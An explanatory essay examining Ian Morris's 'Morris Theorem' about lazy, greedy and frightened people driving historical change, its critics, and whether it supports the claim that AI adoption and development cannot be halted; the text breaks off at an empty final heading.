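# The "Morris Theorem" and the claim that AI adoption cannot be stopped

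## What does the "Morris Theorem" say, and what part does it play in Morris's history?

The "Morris Theorem" is the maxim that lazy, greedy and frightened people who want an easier, richer and safer life cause change in human societies. Ian Morris, a British-born professor of classics and history at Stanford University, proposed it in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), a book that tries to explain how Western countries came to dominate the world. He is also an archaeologist, and his best-known work, according to the Carnegie Council's *Ian Morris*, is on early Iron Age Greece.

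Artificial intelligence promises less work, more money and more security, which appeal to the three motives in the Morris Theorem, so it is easy to infer that nobody can stop people from adopting it. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on the theorem's exact wording and on how much Morris's own theory relies on it.

### The wording, and the debt to Heinlein

In Morris's version, "change is caused by lazy, greedy, frightened people" who are "looking for easier, more profitable, and safer ways to do things". People who quote it often leave out his second sentence, "And they rarely know what they're doing."

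Morris has a rule of thumb about motives, which he jokingly calls a "theorem" and named after himself. In mathematics, a theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions, and Morris offers no such proof.

The second sentence changes the meaning of the first. Together, they describe people who reach for the next small gain and get it, along with consequences that none of them foresaw and many would have refused. The first sentence alone would almost be a compliment to human good sense, since it describes people who want an easier life, look for one and find it.

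The idea comes from the American science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Two versions of his line circulate on quotation sites. Quotewise's *Progress doesn't come from early risers* gives it as "progress is made by lazy men looking for easier ways to do things". In The Quotations Page's *Quotations by Author*, which cites Heinlein's novel *Time Enough for Love*, the lazy men are "trying to find easier ways to do something". At most one of these can be exact, but they mean the same thing, and Morris's phrasing follows the first closely. The novel includes a story on this theme, "The Tale of the Man Who Was Too Lazy to Fail". A summary by the reference publisher EBSCO describes its hero as a very clever military man who gets ahead by finding the less laborious way.

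Morris expanded Heinlein's line considerably. Heinlein's only motive is laziness, which explains labour-saving devices well. Morris added greed and fear, which help explain trade, plunder, city walls and armies. He replaced "progress" with "change", which can be for the worse as well as the better. His remark about ignorance also departs from Heinlein, whose lazy man is gifted and knows what he is after. Some readers have missed how much Morris added. The culture magazine PopMatters, for example, printed the whole maxim, including its ending, as the idea he borrowed from Heinlein.

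### How foragers became farmers

The slow move from foraging to farming shows all three motives and the ignorance. Morris's 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, *Why the West Rules--For Now*, starts at the end of the last Ice Age, some 15,000 years ago. About half a dozen regions then had wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The densest collection was in southwest Asia, in an arc of hills through what are now Iran, Iraq, Turkey, Syria, Jordan and Israel, and farming had begun there by about 9000 BCE. China, Pakistan and parts of the Americas followed a couple of thousand years later.

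Foragers follow ripening plants and migrating animals, which is tiring and limits what they can own. Suppose that a band in those hills finds a stand of wild wheat dense enough to camp beside for longer than usual. Laziness is a reason to stay, since it saves walking. Some of the seed that people spill near the camp comes up the next year. Weeding the patch and scattering more seed brings a bigger harvest, which means more stored food and more surviving children, so greed is enough to explain why people continue. Fear gives them two more reasons. Stored grain is insurance against a bad season, and once the neighbours have more grain and more children, a band that carries on as before has fewer people to defend its land. The band takes up farming through these steps without ever deciding to become farmers.

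The wheat changed at the same time. Wild wheat sheds its seed when it ripens, but a few mutant plants keep theirs, so people who cut whole stalks and carry them home collect a disproportionate share of mutant seed. If they sow from that harvest for enough centuries, the fields fill with wheat that cannot spread without human help, even though nobody intended to breed it.

In *Social Development*, the technical companion to the book, Morris (2010) estimates how much energy each person captured per day in food, fuel and materials together. His estimate for the most developed part of the West is 5,000 kilocalories in 10,000 BCE and 7,000 in 6000 BCE. Daily energy capture therefore rose by an average of about 15 kilocalories per thirty-year generation, the equivalent of a bite of bread, so people can hardly have noticed the change.

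The long-term results of farming were different from what people had wanted. A family that stayed another month beside the wild wheat wanted food, but its distant descendants lived under landlords and kings. Extra food tended to increase the population, which then had to live on fewer and cheaper calories per person. Farming also needed organising. In a podcast interview for the research organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *#134* (2022), Morris contrasts forager bands, which are mostly very egalitarian, with farming societies, which needed roads, ports and irrigation and where hierarchy prevailed as the way to get them.

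Morris infers the motives. Archaeologists find seeds, grindstones and house floors, but no record from 9000 BCE of people feeling lazy or afraid. The farming story shows that small, short-sighted choices could have produced an enormous change, but not that these three motives alone were behind those choices.

### Chaps and maps

A motive that everyone shares cannot explain why people in different places ended up so differently. Morris insists that the Chinese were as lazy, greedy and frightened as the English, so the maxim by itself cannot answer the question in his title or explain why British warships forced their way up the Yangtze in 1842 when no Chinese fleet had come up the Thames.

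Morris sorts the usual answers into two groups. In "long-term lock-in" theories, some difference, perhaps of culture or climate, decided the outcome thousands of years ago. In "short-term accident" theories, East and West were roughly level until about 1800, when luck gave Europeans the use of fossil fuels. He thinks both groups misread the shape of the past, and he offers biology, sociology and geography as his own tools.

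Morris uses biology to establish that people in large groups are much the same. In the talk, he describes humans as "clever chimpanzees", better than most animals at getting what they want and alike all over the world. He examines the evidence for this in his first chapter, which the radio station WBUR published as *"Why the West Rules — For Now" Excerpt*. There he argues that racist theories must be shown to be wrong by evidence, because it is not enough that most people now dislike them. He also works through an awkward case.

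In the 1940s the Harvard archaeologist Hallam Movius noticed that early humans in Africa, Europe and southwest Asia had made shapely stone hand axes, while East Asian sites yielded only rough choppers and flakes. Morris attributes this to the materials available rather than to an inborn difference between East and West, because suitable stone was scarce in the East and bamboo was plentiful. Some finds from the Bose Basin in south China seem to support him. About 800,000 years ago a meteor struck there and set off huge forest fires. Toolmakers returning to the area made hand axes, perhaps because the fires had destroyed the bamboo and exposed usable cobbles, and they stopped making them after a few centuries, when the vegetation had grown back. Morris admits that this is speculation. If he is right, the same toolmakers made whichever tool took less effort, and the maxim applied to them before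 they were fully human.

Sociology is the study of how societies respond to change and what patterns those responses follow. Morris ties one of these patterns directly to the theorem: "when the pressure is on, change takes off." Since the motives are constant, he attributes the pace of change to the trouble people are in. He uses biology and sociology together to explain why societies everywhere have, on the whole, become more capable since the Ice Age.

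Morris explains the differences by geography. He likes to quote an old comic verse that says biography is about chaps and geography is about maps, and he thinks the maps matter more. He rejects religion, culture, great men and bungling idiots as explanations, at least on the scale of millennia, though historians disagree with him about how far individuals can change the course of events. In his account, the maxim explains what drives change, and geography explains where that change leads.

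In the History News Network's *Ian Morris's Big Idea*, Morris argues that geography determines how societies develop, but that social development also determines what geography means. Mesopotamia, the plain between the Tigris and the Euphrates, had too little rain for the first farmers and was a poor place to live until people there mastered irrigation in about 5000 BCE. The plain then fed more people than the hills where farming began, and those hills became a backwater.

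The Atlantic did the same for western Europe. Because of the winds, the voyage to the Americas is about 3,000 miles from western Europe and about 6,000 from China, but this didn't matter until ships could make the crossing. Chinese inventors developed such ships, as well as working guns, between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, and both spread fast. The oldest known gun, from Manchuria, dates from 1288, and within forty years someone had drawn a better one in a manuscript now in Oxford. Greed and fear were presumably as strong at one end of Eurasia as at the other, but Europeans lived half as far from the Americas.

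This is a looser determinism than "maps, not chaps" suggests. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Morris denies that the energy available to a society determines what kind of society it must be. "Energy flows set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make", he says, and people then choose without knowing which choice is right. Some people do well as a result, while others suffer badly.

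### Measuring social development

To find out which of the rival theories fits, Morris needed to know when the West had been ahead, and in what. He measures this by social development, meaning a society's ability to shape its physical, economic, social and intellectual surroundings to its own ends. By "West" and "East" he means the societies that grew out of the first farming regions at either end of Eurasia, and he compares the most developed part, or core, of each. The Western core moves from the hills of southwest Asia through Mesopotamia, Egypt and Rome to the United States. The Eastern core stays in the Yellow River and Yangtze valleys for most of its history and includes Japan by 1900.

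The social development index gives each core a score on four traits. Energy capture is the energy used per person per day in every form. For organisation the measure is the size of the largest city, on the theory that a big city takes a lot of organising. The others are war-making capacity and information technology, which covers how many people can read, write and count and what machines they have to help them. Each trait carries 250 points. The core that does best on a trait in the year 2000 gets all 250, and every other score, at any date, is in proportion:

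score = 250 × (the core's figure ÷ the highest figure in 2000)

In 2000, Americans each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, so Morris gives the West 250 points for energy. The Japanese each used 104,000, so the East gets 113 (250 × 104,000 ÷ 230,000). Morris counts the four traits equally, following Raoul Naroll, an anthropologist of the 1950s who saw no obvious reason to give one trait more weight than another.

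The four scores add up to these totals:

| Date | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| 1 CE | 43.30 | 34.20 |
| 1100 CE | 30.76 | 42.17 |
| 1800 CE | 50.63 | 49.78 |
| 2000 CE | 906.37 | 564.83 |

On these figures, the East overtook the West in 541 CE and led until 1773, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Western dominance was fixed in ancient times. The West had also led for most of the time before 541, so it is hard to attribute its dominance to an accident around 1800.

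Morris's scores are more precise than the evidence justifies, as he knows. He calls index-building "chainsaw art" and says that his scores are bound to be wrong, so what matters is how wrong. The pattern would survive errors of 10 percent, but errors of 20 percent would undermine the book's argument. He thinks errors that large are impossible because they would imply absurd results. If every Western score were raised by a fifth and every Eastern score cut by a fifth, for example, ancient Rome would score only five points below the industrial Japan of 1900. This is a fair test, but it compares the index with what historians already believe, so it cannot catch a mistake that they all share.

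In 1 CE, energy made up 78 percent of the Western score on Morris's index, while war-making and information technology together contributed 0.16 of a point. Until the nineteenth century, the index is in effect a measure of energy with some allowance for big cities. During the twentieth century, war-making capacity in the West rose fifty-fold and information technology about eighty-fold, while energy per person little more than doubled. Morris has also projected that the score will reach around 5,000 points by about 2100.

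By Morris's definition, modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but he says explicitly that this leaves open whether the modern Japanese are any wiser, worthier or happier. The maxim is neutral in the same way. People who look for easier, more profitable and safer ways to do things tend to raise their society's development score over the long run, but they may or may not be better off for it.

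### Hard ceilings

The score also falls, sometimes for centuries. Morris argues that growth creates the forces that undermine it, which he calls the paradox of development. Farming fed more people, who then needed more food. The empires that stretched across Eurasia from Rome to Han China made the steppes between them a route for trade, but also for raiders and migrants, whom the empires struggled to control. Morris finds the same five troubles recurring in the great collapses: mass migration, state failure, famine, epidemic disease and climate change. The score can fall without any change in people's motives. A frightened family fleeing a famine is still looking for a safer way to live, and enough such families can help cause a frontier to collapse.

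Societies can often overcome limits on their growth through invention, as they did with irrigation. But at certain levels the usual improvements are no longer enough, and a society reaches what Morris calls a hard ceiling, which it cannot break through without a new source of energy or a new way of organising itself. For farming empires, the ceiling came from the land. Food, firewood, fodder for draught animals and fibre for clothing all had to grow on it, so more of one eventually meant less of another. Wind and water power helped only a little. Morris estimates that energy capture levelled off at just over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day.

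Under Rome, the Western score was 43.30 in 1 CE and again in 100 CE. It fell to 28.47 by 700, when the largest Western city was an eighth of the size Rome had been, and the West did not regain its Roman score until the eighteenth century. China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) reached the same level a thousand years after Rome. The Eastern score was 42.73 in 1200, after northern invaders had already taken half the country, and 36.45 in 1400, after the Mongols had conquered all of it.

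The two empires, though far apart in time and place, stalled within a point of each other. This supports the idea of a ceiling, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. For most of this period Morris has no direct statistics on energy, so he starts from a "normal" figure for each type of economy and adjusts it to the local evidence. This method tends to produce similar figures for two advanced farming empires. The evidence that both rose, stalled and declined is firmer, because it does not depend on the exact height of the peak.

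Coal allowed energy capture to rise past its earlier limit. Song ironmasters had burned coal in their furnaces, but people learned to turn its heat into motion in eighteenth-century Britain. Manufacturers there wanted lower costs because the Atlantic trade had pushed up wages and they had to compete with cheaper rivals abroad. This gave them good reason to look for machines that would replace labour and for fuel to run them. Western energy capture rose from 38,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1800 to 92,000 in 1900.

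## Does the maxim explain history, or only redescribe it?

The laziness in the Morris Theorem can explain why foragers settled beside wild wheat, but it could equally explain why another band moved on, because weeding and grinding are hard work. Fear can likewise explain why one ruler buys cannon to use against his neighbours and why another bans them to keep them from his subjects.

The maxim is almost unfalsifiable, meaning that very few possible events could count against it. It names three motives, ease, profit and safety, but gives them no weights. If a historian can set the weights after learning what people did, the maxim can explain both adopting a thing and refusing it, as long as the choice was better in at least one of the three respects. Only people who knowingly chose what was harder, less profitable and more dangerous all at once would count against it. Hermits and martyrs do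 this, but they are rare, so a historian learns little from a maxim that rules out nothing else.

Jason Collins (2011), in *Morris's Why the West Rules For Now*, did not dispute the maxim as a description of people. He complained that the book's theory, when it finally came, was weak, and that Morris had framed it in "what might be described as slogans". Collins also asked whose motives were supposed to matter. Most people in the 1400s were trying to raise their family's income or get more out of a business, yet Morris spends most of his time on the problems of states. A choice that is easy and profitable for a court may be neither for a merchant, and the maxim doesn't help predict which of them will get their way.

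Morris thinks his theory can be tested. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he argues that if geography matters as much as he believes, the great turning points should not depend on the quirks of one statesman, and similar things should happen repeatedly in similar conditions. In *Stop making sense*, Morris (2022) lists further tests for evolutionism, his school of thought, which explains social change by a process somewhat like natural selection. Farming societies should generally be more unequal than foraging ones, larger cities should be more hierarchical than smaller ones, and governments and cities should appear first where farming did.

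The theory could fail these tests, but they are about how geography and farming affect societies. None of them involves laziness, greed or fear, so the maxim could survive even if the theory failed every one.

The maxim explains history better when historians can measure costs separately from people's choices. Greek engineers in ancient Alexandria built doors that opened by steam power. People admired them but didn't use steam in industry, because labour was cheap and owners could use violence to make it cheaper. Rulers also tended to distrust tinkerers, whom they found subversive and hard to command. In eighteenth-century England, where wages were high, the first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, replacing teams of horses that ate expensive fodder. This explanation is testable because historians can look up the price of labour and fodder without knowing who bought an engine,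 but the maxim contributes only the assumption that people respond to prices.

### Ice Age graves and fishermen's pyramids

People also act for honour, for their gods and for ideas about how to live. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow put such choices at the centre of *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), a history of early societies. They argue that people have always been conscious political actors, able to move away, disobey and remake their relations with one another. In an extract published by Sapiens, *Do Things Have to Be This Way?*, they write that the usual accounts of human history "simply aren't true" and are also politically dire and dull.

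Graeber and Wengrow draw some of their evidence from the Great Plains of North America. In the nineteenth century the Cheyenne and their neighbours spent most of the year in tiny bands without chiefs. For several weeks each autumn they gathered to hunt bison, and appointed chiefs and a police force that could whip or kill offenders. Then they dispersed and the chiefs lost their power. Graeber and Wengrow take this as a sign that people could try a form of government and then discard it. Morris replies that the chiefs' authority depended on the food supply. Once the bison had gone, there was no joint work to direct and not enough food for a large camp.

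Sungir, a site northeast of Moscow, is a harder case. About 34,000 years ago, foragers there buried several of their dead, including children, in red ochre and clothes sewn with thousands of ivory beads. Beside them they laid rods made from straightened mammoth tusks. The beads alone took thousands of hours to carve. If the graves dated from 2000 BCE, Morris says, archaeologists would assume they belonged to a powerful chief and his heirs, but foragers are not supposed to have had such chiefs.

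In *Unfreezing the ice age*, Graeber and Wengrow point to similar "princely" burials across much of western Eurasia and conclude that human society had no original form. In the book they add that a surprising number of the skeletons are deformed, and that a ruling class would hardly have been mostly "hunchbacks, giants and dwarfs". They suspect that the dead were unusual people thought to have been touched by a god, and that these people's power was brief and partly a performance.

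The coast of Peru is another anomaly, because fishing peoples built monuments there. A cold current brings enormous shoals of anchovies and sardines to the surface. By 6000 BCE people lived mainly by fishing, and some dived so much that bony spurs had grown in their ear canals. Fishing peoples were building mounds before 3700 BCE, and they moved 100,000 tonnes of stone for the platform of one pyramid.

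Morris answered in a second interview with 80,000 Hours, in 2023, that both peoples lived where food was unusually concentrated. Ice Age mammoth and reindeer had to pass through a few narrow places, and whoever held one could control the supply and become something like a chief. The Peruvian fisheries offered a similar opportunity. He guesses that the pyramid builders captured 8,000 to 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for ordinary foragers. But without farming, their chiefs could not expand their power and become kings.

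The best evidence for this is that the rich European graves disappeared between about 15,000 and 12,000 years ago, as the climate warmed, the mammoth died out and the remaining game scattered. If people had simply chosen to bury their dead lavishly, it would be odd for them to stop just as the herds dispersed.

So foragers probably needed a rich food supply to make such graves. It is less clear that the maxim explains why they wanted to make them. A lazy, greedy and frightened person with food to spare has no obvious reason to spend months carving beads and then bury them with a child. Perhaps a grand funeral advertised a family's rank, and rank brought food and protection. But if greed includes the desire for rank, it can include almost anything. Morris thinks that status matters a great deal, and says in the same interview that most human violence is about reputation and sexual competition,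 and that people fight less often over resources.

Morris also admits that archaeologists like him have been too quick to ignore anomalies, and he praises Graeber and Wengrow for emphasizing them. But he objects that they never specify how many exceptions would refute evolutionism. By his count there are few. Foragers put up a row of posts at Stonehenge, for instance, while early farmers built tens of thousands of long barrows and enclosures across England. He concedes that nobody knows why a few ancient cities managed without palaces or royal tombs. But a strong trend among most societies does not show that either those societies or the exceptions had no choice.

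Religion raises the same difficulty. In Parry's *The Shape of History* (2013), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama says that Morris takes ideas too lightly, citing Max Weber's argument that the Protestant Reformation helped to shape capitalism. Morris holds that each age gets the culture it needs. He attributes Confucianism, Buddhism, Greek philosophy and the Hebrew Bible, which all took shape between 800 and 200 BCE, to growing populations and stronger states. Kings who had claimed a special connection to the gods became managers, and new thinkers taught that people could reach the divine by themselves.

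Morris and several colleagues later tested whether such movements appear once energy capture and income reach a certain level. He calls the case plausible but not conclusive. Even if the case is right, it explains why these movements arose when they did, but not why China got Confucius and Judah got the prophets.

### The end of the Ming voyages

In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty sent the admiral Zheng He as far as East Africa with ships much larger than any in Europe, but the voyages then stopped. Some historians attribute the end of the voyages to a few emperors, which would make this a case of individuals changing history by giving up a technology they already had.

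By Morris's count, the court made this decision seven or eight times. Each time someone proposed new voyages, the reigning emperor consulted his most senior officials and scholars, and they advised against them. As far as they knew, the Pacific led nowhere. Merchants could make money in the Indian Ocean without gigantic fleets. Morris compares the fleets to the Apollo Moon landings and thinks the officials were right, given what they knew.

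Europe's experts were also right when they told Columbus that Asia was much too far to reach by sailing west. Several courts turned him down before Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain funded him. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Morris, suggested that the number of courts made the difference. If each ruler has a one-in-ten chance of backing such a scheme and decides independently, the chance that at least one of ten will back it is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

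Morris answered that Chinese promoters had several chances too, because they could try one emperor after another. On the same assumptions, eight attempts would have a 57 percent chance of success. But eight appeals to the same civil service would not be independent, because officials with the same training and maps tend to give the same advice. A refusal in China also applied to the whole empire, whereas Columbus could go to Spain after Portugal refused him.

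Morris's other reply is more convincing. He says that only a wall down the middle of the Atlantic could have kept Europeans from reaching the Americas. In 1500 the Portuguese captain Pedro Álvares Cabral, bound for India, swung far out into the Atlantic to avoid headwinds off Africa and ran into Brazil. Even if every king had refused Columbus, some European would soon have found the Americas by accident.

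That answers the question better for Europe than for China. Collins thinks that even if the map had been reversed, the Chinese would probably have missed the Americas unless Zheng He had found them, because few Chinese explorers were at sea by then. Morris would say that the Chinese stayed at home because exploration solved none of China's problems. The maxim can't be used to decide between these explanations, because officials who saved money and monarchs who gambled it were both looking after their interests.

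### Decades and millennia

Morris applies the same argument to dictators. In a passage that Mal Warwick on Books quotes, he writes that they merely sped up or slowed down changes already under way, and that even Mao Zedong "only managed to postpone China's industrial takeoff".

Mao ruled from 1949 to 1976, and tens of millions of people starved during his Great Leap Forward. Someone born in China in 1940 was thirty-six when Mao died. Yet the delay to China's development under him hardly registers on Morris's social development index. The index's Eastern energy score for 2000 is based on Japan, so China could have stayed poor for another century without changing that score. Using Japan is reasonable in a book about which end of Eurasia led, but it makes the index almost useless for judging how long a government can hold something back in its own country.

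Morris conceded to Wiblin and Harris that individuals and accidents matter more "the smaller you make your question." He thinks Europeans would still have come to dominate the world without the engineer James Watt and his backer Matthew Boulton, but it would have taken longer, and the Netherlands or northern France might have led the way. It might instead have happened sooner, because Watt's patent held up rival engine builders for about two decades, and he refused to experiment with the high-pressure steam that railways later needed.

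Delays can be much longer than that. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, had about 15,000 people at its height and was deserted by 1400 CE. Graeber and Wengrow think its people walked away from violent rulers. Morris replies that societies left alone after a collapse tend to rebuild complex institutions within a few centuries, and he suspects that North Americans would have done so by the nineteenth or twentieth century if Europeans had not conquered them. Nobody can check this, but even if he is right, some fifteen generations would have lived and died without a new Cahokia. People were presumably lazy, greedy and frightened throughout the more than sixteen centuries between the steam doors of Alexandria and England's mine engines, so knowing their motives would not have helped anyone guess when those engines would appear.

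Morris makes an exception for leaders with nuclear weapons. He says the first individual who could have changed the balance of development between East and West was John F. Kennedy, who could have caused a nuclear war in 1962. Quite a lot of people now have that power.

Earlier collapses were also regional. After Rome and Song China stalled, other regions could try again, and after the Second World War an undamaged North America helped the world recover. So a local failure hardly mattered from what Morris calls a "god's-eye view". But a nuclear war might leave no undamaged region to start the recovery. Morris's evidence that individuals make little difference in the long run comes almost entirely from centuries in which no one could do that much harm.

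## How does the maxim become an argument that AI cannot be stopped?

No author seems to have applied the Morris Theorem to AI by name. Morris himself has discussed AI at length, but without using the maxim. The argument from one to the other is therefore a reconstruction, and it goes like this:

1. People adopt whatever makes their lives easier, more profitable or safer.
2. AI does all three.
3. Those who abstain lose ground to those who don't.
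4. A halt would therefore need nearly everyone to act against their own motives, and to go on doing so.

The argument starts from the maxim's first sentence, but the second, about people rarely knowing what they are doing, makes it stronger. Foreseeing a harm may deter people from causing it. The prospect of landlords and kings could not have deterred the families who weeded wild wheat, because nobody had yet imagined either. If the worst effects of AI are as hard to imagine, fear of them will do little to deter the people who cause them.

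### Ten million accounts in six weeks

In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse, a personal AI agent that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that about a quarter of them use Muse every day, and that they shop with it and connect it to their email and calendars (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026).

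These are mostly chores, so laziness is probably the main attraction. Greed is easiest to see on Meta's side. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company intends to keep Muse free for most people and take a share of what they buy through it, and that Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. As for fear, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises the agent as secure and private. But people need that reassurance mainly because they are giving Muse access to their mail and money, so this is a weak example of AI making anyone safer.

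Ten million accounts in six weeks is very fast, but it is less than 3 percent of the population of the two countries, and three quarters of the account holders don't use Muse daily. The figures also don't include people's reasons for signing up, which could have been curiosity or a friend's example. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes adoption as a continuum from shallow to deep, which depends on habits, emotions and social context. Someone who opens an account and forgets about it has adopted AI only shallowly and could easily give it up.

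In a survey of experts for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), 82 percent thought AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years. But most of them also wanted institutions to organise a response, which would make little sense if they thought nobody could affect the outcome.

### What happens to those who abstain

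In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Morris (2013) defended a general version of the claim about competition. He said he was free to give up his job and live by hunting and gathering, but would probably eat something poisonous and be dead by the end of the week. He argued that people whose decisions don't fit their material circumstances "tend not to flourish", and their solutions disappear. He thinks the same happened to whole societies after the Ice Age. Perhaps nine in ten of those that outgrew their food supply failed to develop farming, and the few that succeeded took over from the rest because their populations grew so much.

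In *AI and the future of the humanities*, the literary critic Henry Oliver (2026) makes a similar point about scholarship, without mentioning Morris. He describes checking a claim that few eighteenth-century moralists besides Adam Smith used the phrase "self-command". Instead of reading a great many old books, he questioned two AI models for about 45 minutes. He was left "a little depressed" because their dominance in such work seemed inevitable. Even if established scholars refuse to use AI, he expects newcomers to use it to compete with them. He asks how long people will be able to choose to know less so that humans can do the work, and acknowledges that it might be a long time.

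Competition is much gentler in some places than in others. Nobody protected foragers from their farming neighbours. But a university can decide what kind of work earns a degree or a post, so a scholar there who abstains from AI may lose nothing. A small firm selling translations has no such protection. The argument is therefore strongest where customers or enemies can quickly punish those who abstain and no authority protects them.

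### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose that 20 firms or governments could each go ahead with some AI system, and that each has a 95 percent chance of abstaining, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 abstain is only 36 percent (0.95²⁰). If each has a 99.5 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that all do rises to 90 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a halt that depends on everyone needs extraordinary reliability from each participant. Wiblin's calculation about Columbus and the courts of Europe had the same form.

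Universal abstention becomes less likely over time. If each actor has a 0.995 probability of abstaining in a given year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that all 20 abstain for ten years falls to 37 percent (0.995²⁰⁰).

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a frightening accident persuaded either all 20 or none of them, the chance that all abstain would be 95 percent, the same as for a single actor. Fear can also make abstention less likely, since one government that stops abstaining may frighten the others into following.

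Enforcement raises the probability for each actor separately, and Morris himself describes a large example. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimates that the chance of dying violently was about one in ten in the Ice Age and about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. He attributes the decline to rulers who had taken power by force, not to people becoming nicer. These rulers wanted their subjects to plough fields and pay taxes, so they punished them for killing one another until people no longer gained from violence.

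Lazy, greedy and frightened people gave up something that had often been profitable because someone changed the consequences, and their motives didn't have to change. If governments could also change the consequences for AI, halting it would not require nearly everyone to act against their motives.

They often can within a country, but it is much harder between countries because no government rules the others. Morris thinks that Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 partly filled that role by making war too risky for most states, but that rival powers increasingly doubt whether the United States can still do it.

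### Using AI and building it

The arithmetic has different implications for adoption, the uptake of existing systems, and for frontier development, the building of more capable ones.

Adoption involves millions of people. If each of a million people abstained with a probability of 0.995, some would almost certainly adopt AI, but only about 5,000 would. Most governments would consider a law with 99.5% compliance a success. A restriction on adoption can therefore work without everyone complying, so the probability that everyone complies is the wrong test of whether it would work.

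Whether every actor abstains is closer to the right test for frontier development, because a single developer that carries on may produce a system that everyone else has to live with. But only a few organisations can do the work, which makes it more likely that all of them abstain. If five actors each abstain independently with a probability of 0.95, all five do so 77 percent of the time.

The motives for adoption and frontier development also differ. The wide use of AI "is already a fact", as the Hoover Institution puts it, so a government that wanted to end adoption would have to take away something people already rely on. People don't yet rely on frontier systems that haven't been built. The lazy motive therefore supports adoption directly, but supports frontier development mostly through the money users bring in. That money may be considerable, since Meta is adding computing capacity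 to serve more than a billion Muse users within a few years.

Stopping frontier development would not stop adoption either. Morris told 80,000 Hours that if progress in Silicon Valley ended that afternoon, the technology that people already had would still multiply what they could do.

### What Morris has said about AI

Morris reached the subject through his social development index. He extended the growth of the twentieth century into the future and projected that the index would rise from 906 points in 2000 to around 5,000 by about 2100. That one century would bring over four times as much development as the whole period since the Ice Age. On the same basis, he said in the 2013 talk, the East would catch up with the West in 2103.

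Morris calls the projection linear and rather conservative, which is a little misleading. The Western score rose by only about 856 points between 1800 and 2000, so adding the same number of points every century would leave it far below 5,000. The projection instead assumes constant percentage growth of about 1.7 percent a year. Continuing at that rate for a century is a bold assumption with some strange implications. Morris calculates that the largest cities would have 140 million people by 2100, and says he can hardly imagine how such a city would function.

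Morris doesn't treat 5,000 points as a forecast. He expects the leading powers to change places and human beings to be transformed, unless some disaster comes first. The projection assumes that nothing will stop growth, so it isn't evidence that AI is unstoppable.

Morris has changed his view of what the transformation would be. In 2010 he imagined people's brains joined in a giant computer network. In 2015 he thought technology might turn humans into "post-humans", as different from people today as people today are from Neanderthals (Stanford News, *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says*, 2015). By October 2023 he was thinking of machines as a separate kind of intelligence, which might have little interest in merging with humans.

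In that interview he said that AI would become "an unstoppable force". He compared trying to prevent it with trying to stop a more intelligent species from replacing a less intelligent one, as happened repeatedly in human evolution. He said that Neanderthals probably couldn't conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organise a response, and that people today are fooling themselves if they think they can do better. He also said it was "just wrong" to think that people need only decide what they want from machine intelligence and can then shape the world accordingly.

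In the argument based on the maxim, AI spreads because people want it, whereas in Morris's comparison, what people want hardly matters once a more intelligent competitor exists. The comparison is about future machines that reproduce and improve themselves, and it has little bearing on whether an office can do without a chatbot.

The comparison also has a weakness, because people fund AI and discuss whether to continue developing it, while Neanderthals had no such role in the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. Morris partly answers this by arguing that earlier humans did produce their successors, by having children slightly different from themselves, and had no control over the result. He grants that people have some influence over how machines evolve, but thinks it foolish to suppose that theirs is the only influence. Still, people have more influence than the Neanderthals had, and they are already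 discussing the threat that he says they cannot conceive of.

He also argued to Wiblin that if all invention stopped, people would be left burning coal and oil in a world full of nuclear weapons, and the result would be collapse. This is a good argument against freezing technology in general, but a weaker one against freezing AI, because engineers could keep improving solar panels without building more capable models, though perhaps more slowly.

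Morris comes closest to the maxim when he talks about students. Many of his colleagues regarded ChatGPT as a way to cheat, while he thought every student now had a skilful research assistant and saw no reason to ban it. But he said that the more he learned about AI, the less equipped he felt to write about it in detail, and he suggested that a historian should work with someone who understood the technology. He does not seem to have returned to the subject in public since.

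### Fear of AI and fear of rivals

The argument depends on frightened people turning to AI, but some are frightened of AI itself. Fortune (2026) compares people who dread chatbots with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not go to the sirens. Boston University's *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers* (2025) says that employees who feel that AI undermines their competence, autonomy or sense of belonging may avoid or quietly oppose it.

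Defenders of the argument can reply that fear of a rival usually outweighs fear of AI. The harm from AI may be vague and years away, while a competitor's new product or a hostile army's new weapon is a definite and immediate problem. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects the claim that AI is inevitable, but in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) he concedes that if China and Russia are developing autonomous weapons, the case for American investment is compelling. He objects that people who give in to this reasoning completely will overlook the chance to agree on limits with their adversaries.

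Two frightened governments can end up with an arms race or a treaty, depending a good deal on whether each can check what the other is doing. The maxim doesn't address whether they can. Similarly, Odysseus's fear would not have saved him without the rope, because he begged his crew to let him go once he heard the Sirens' song.

### The value of effort

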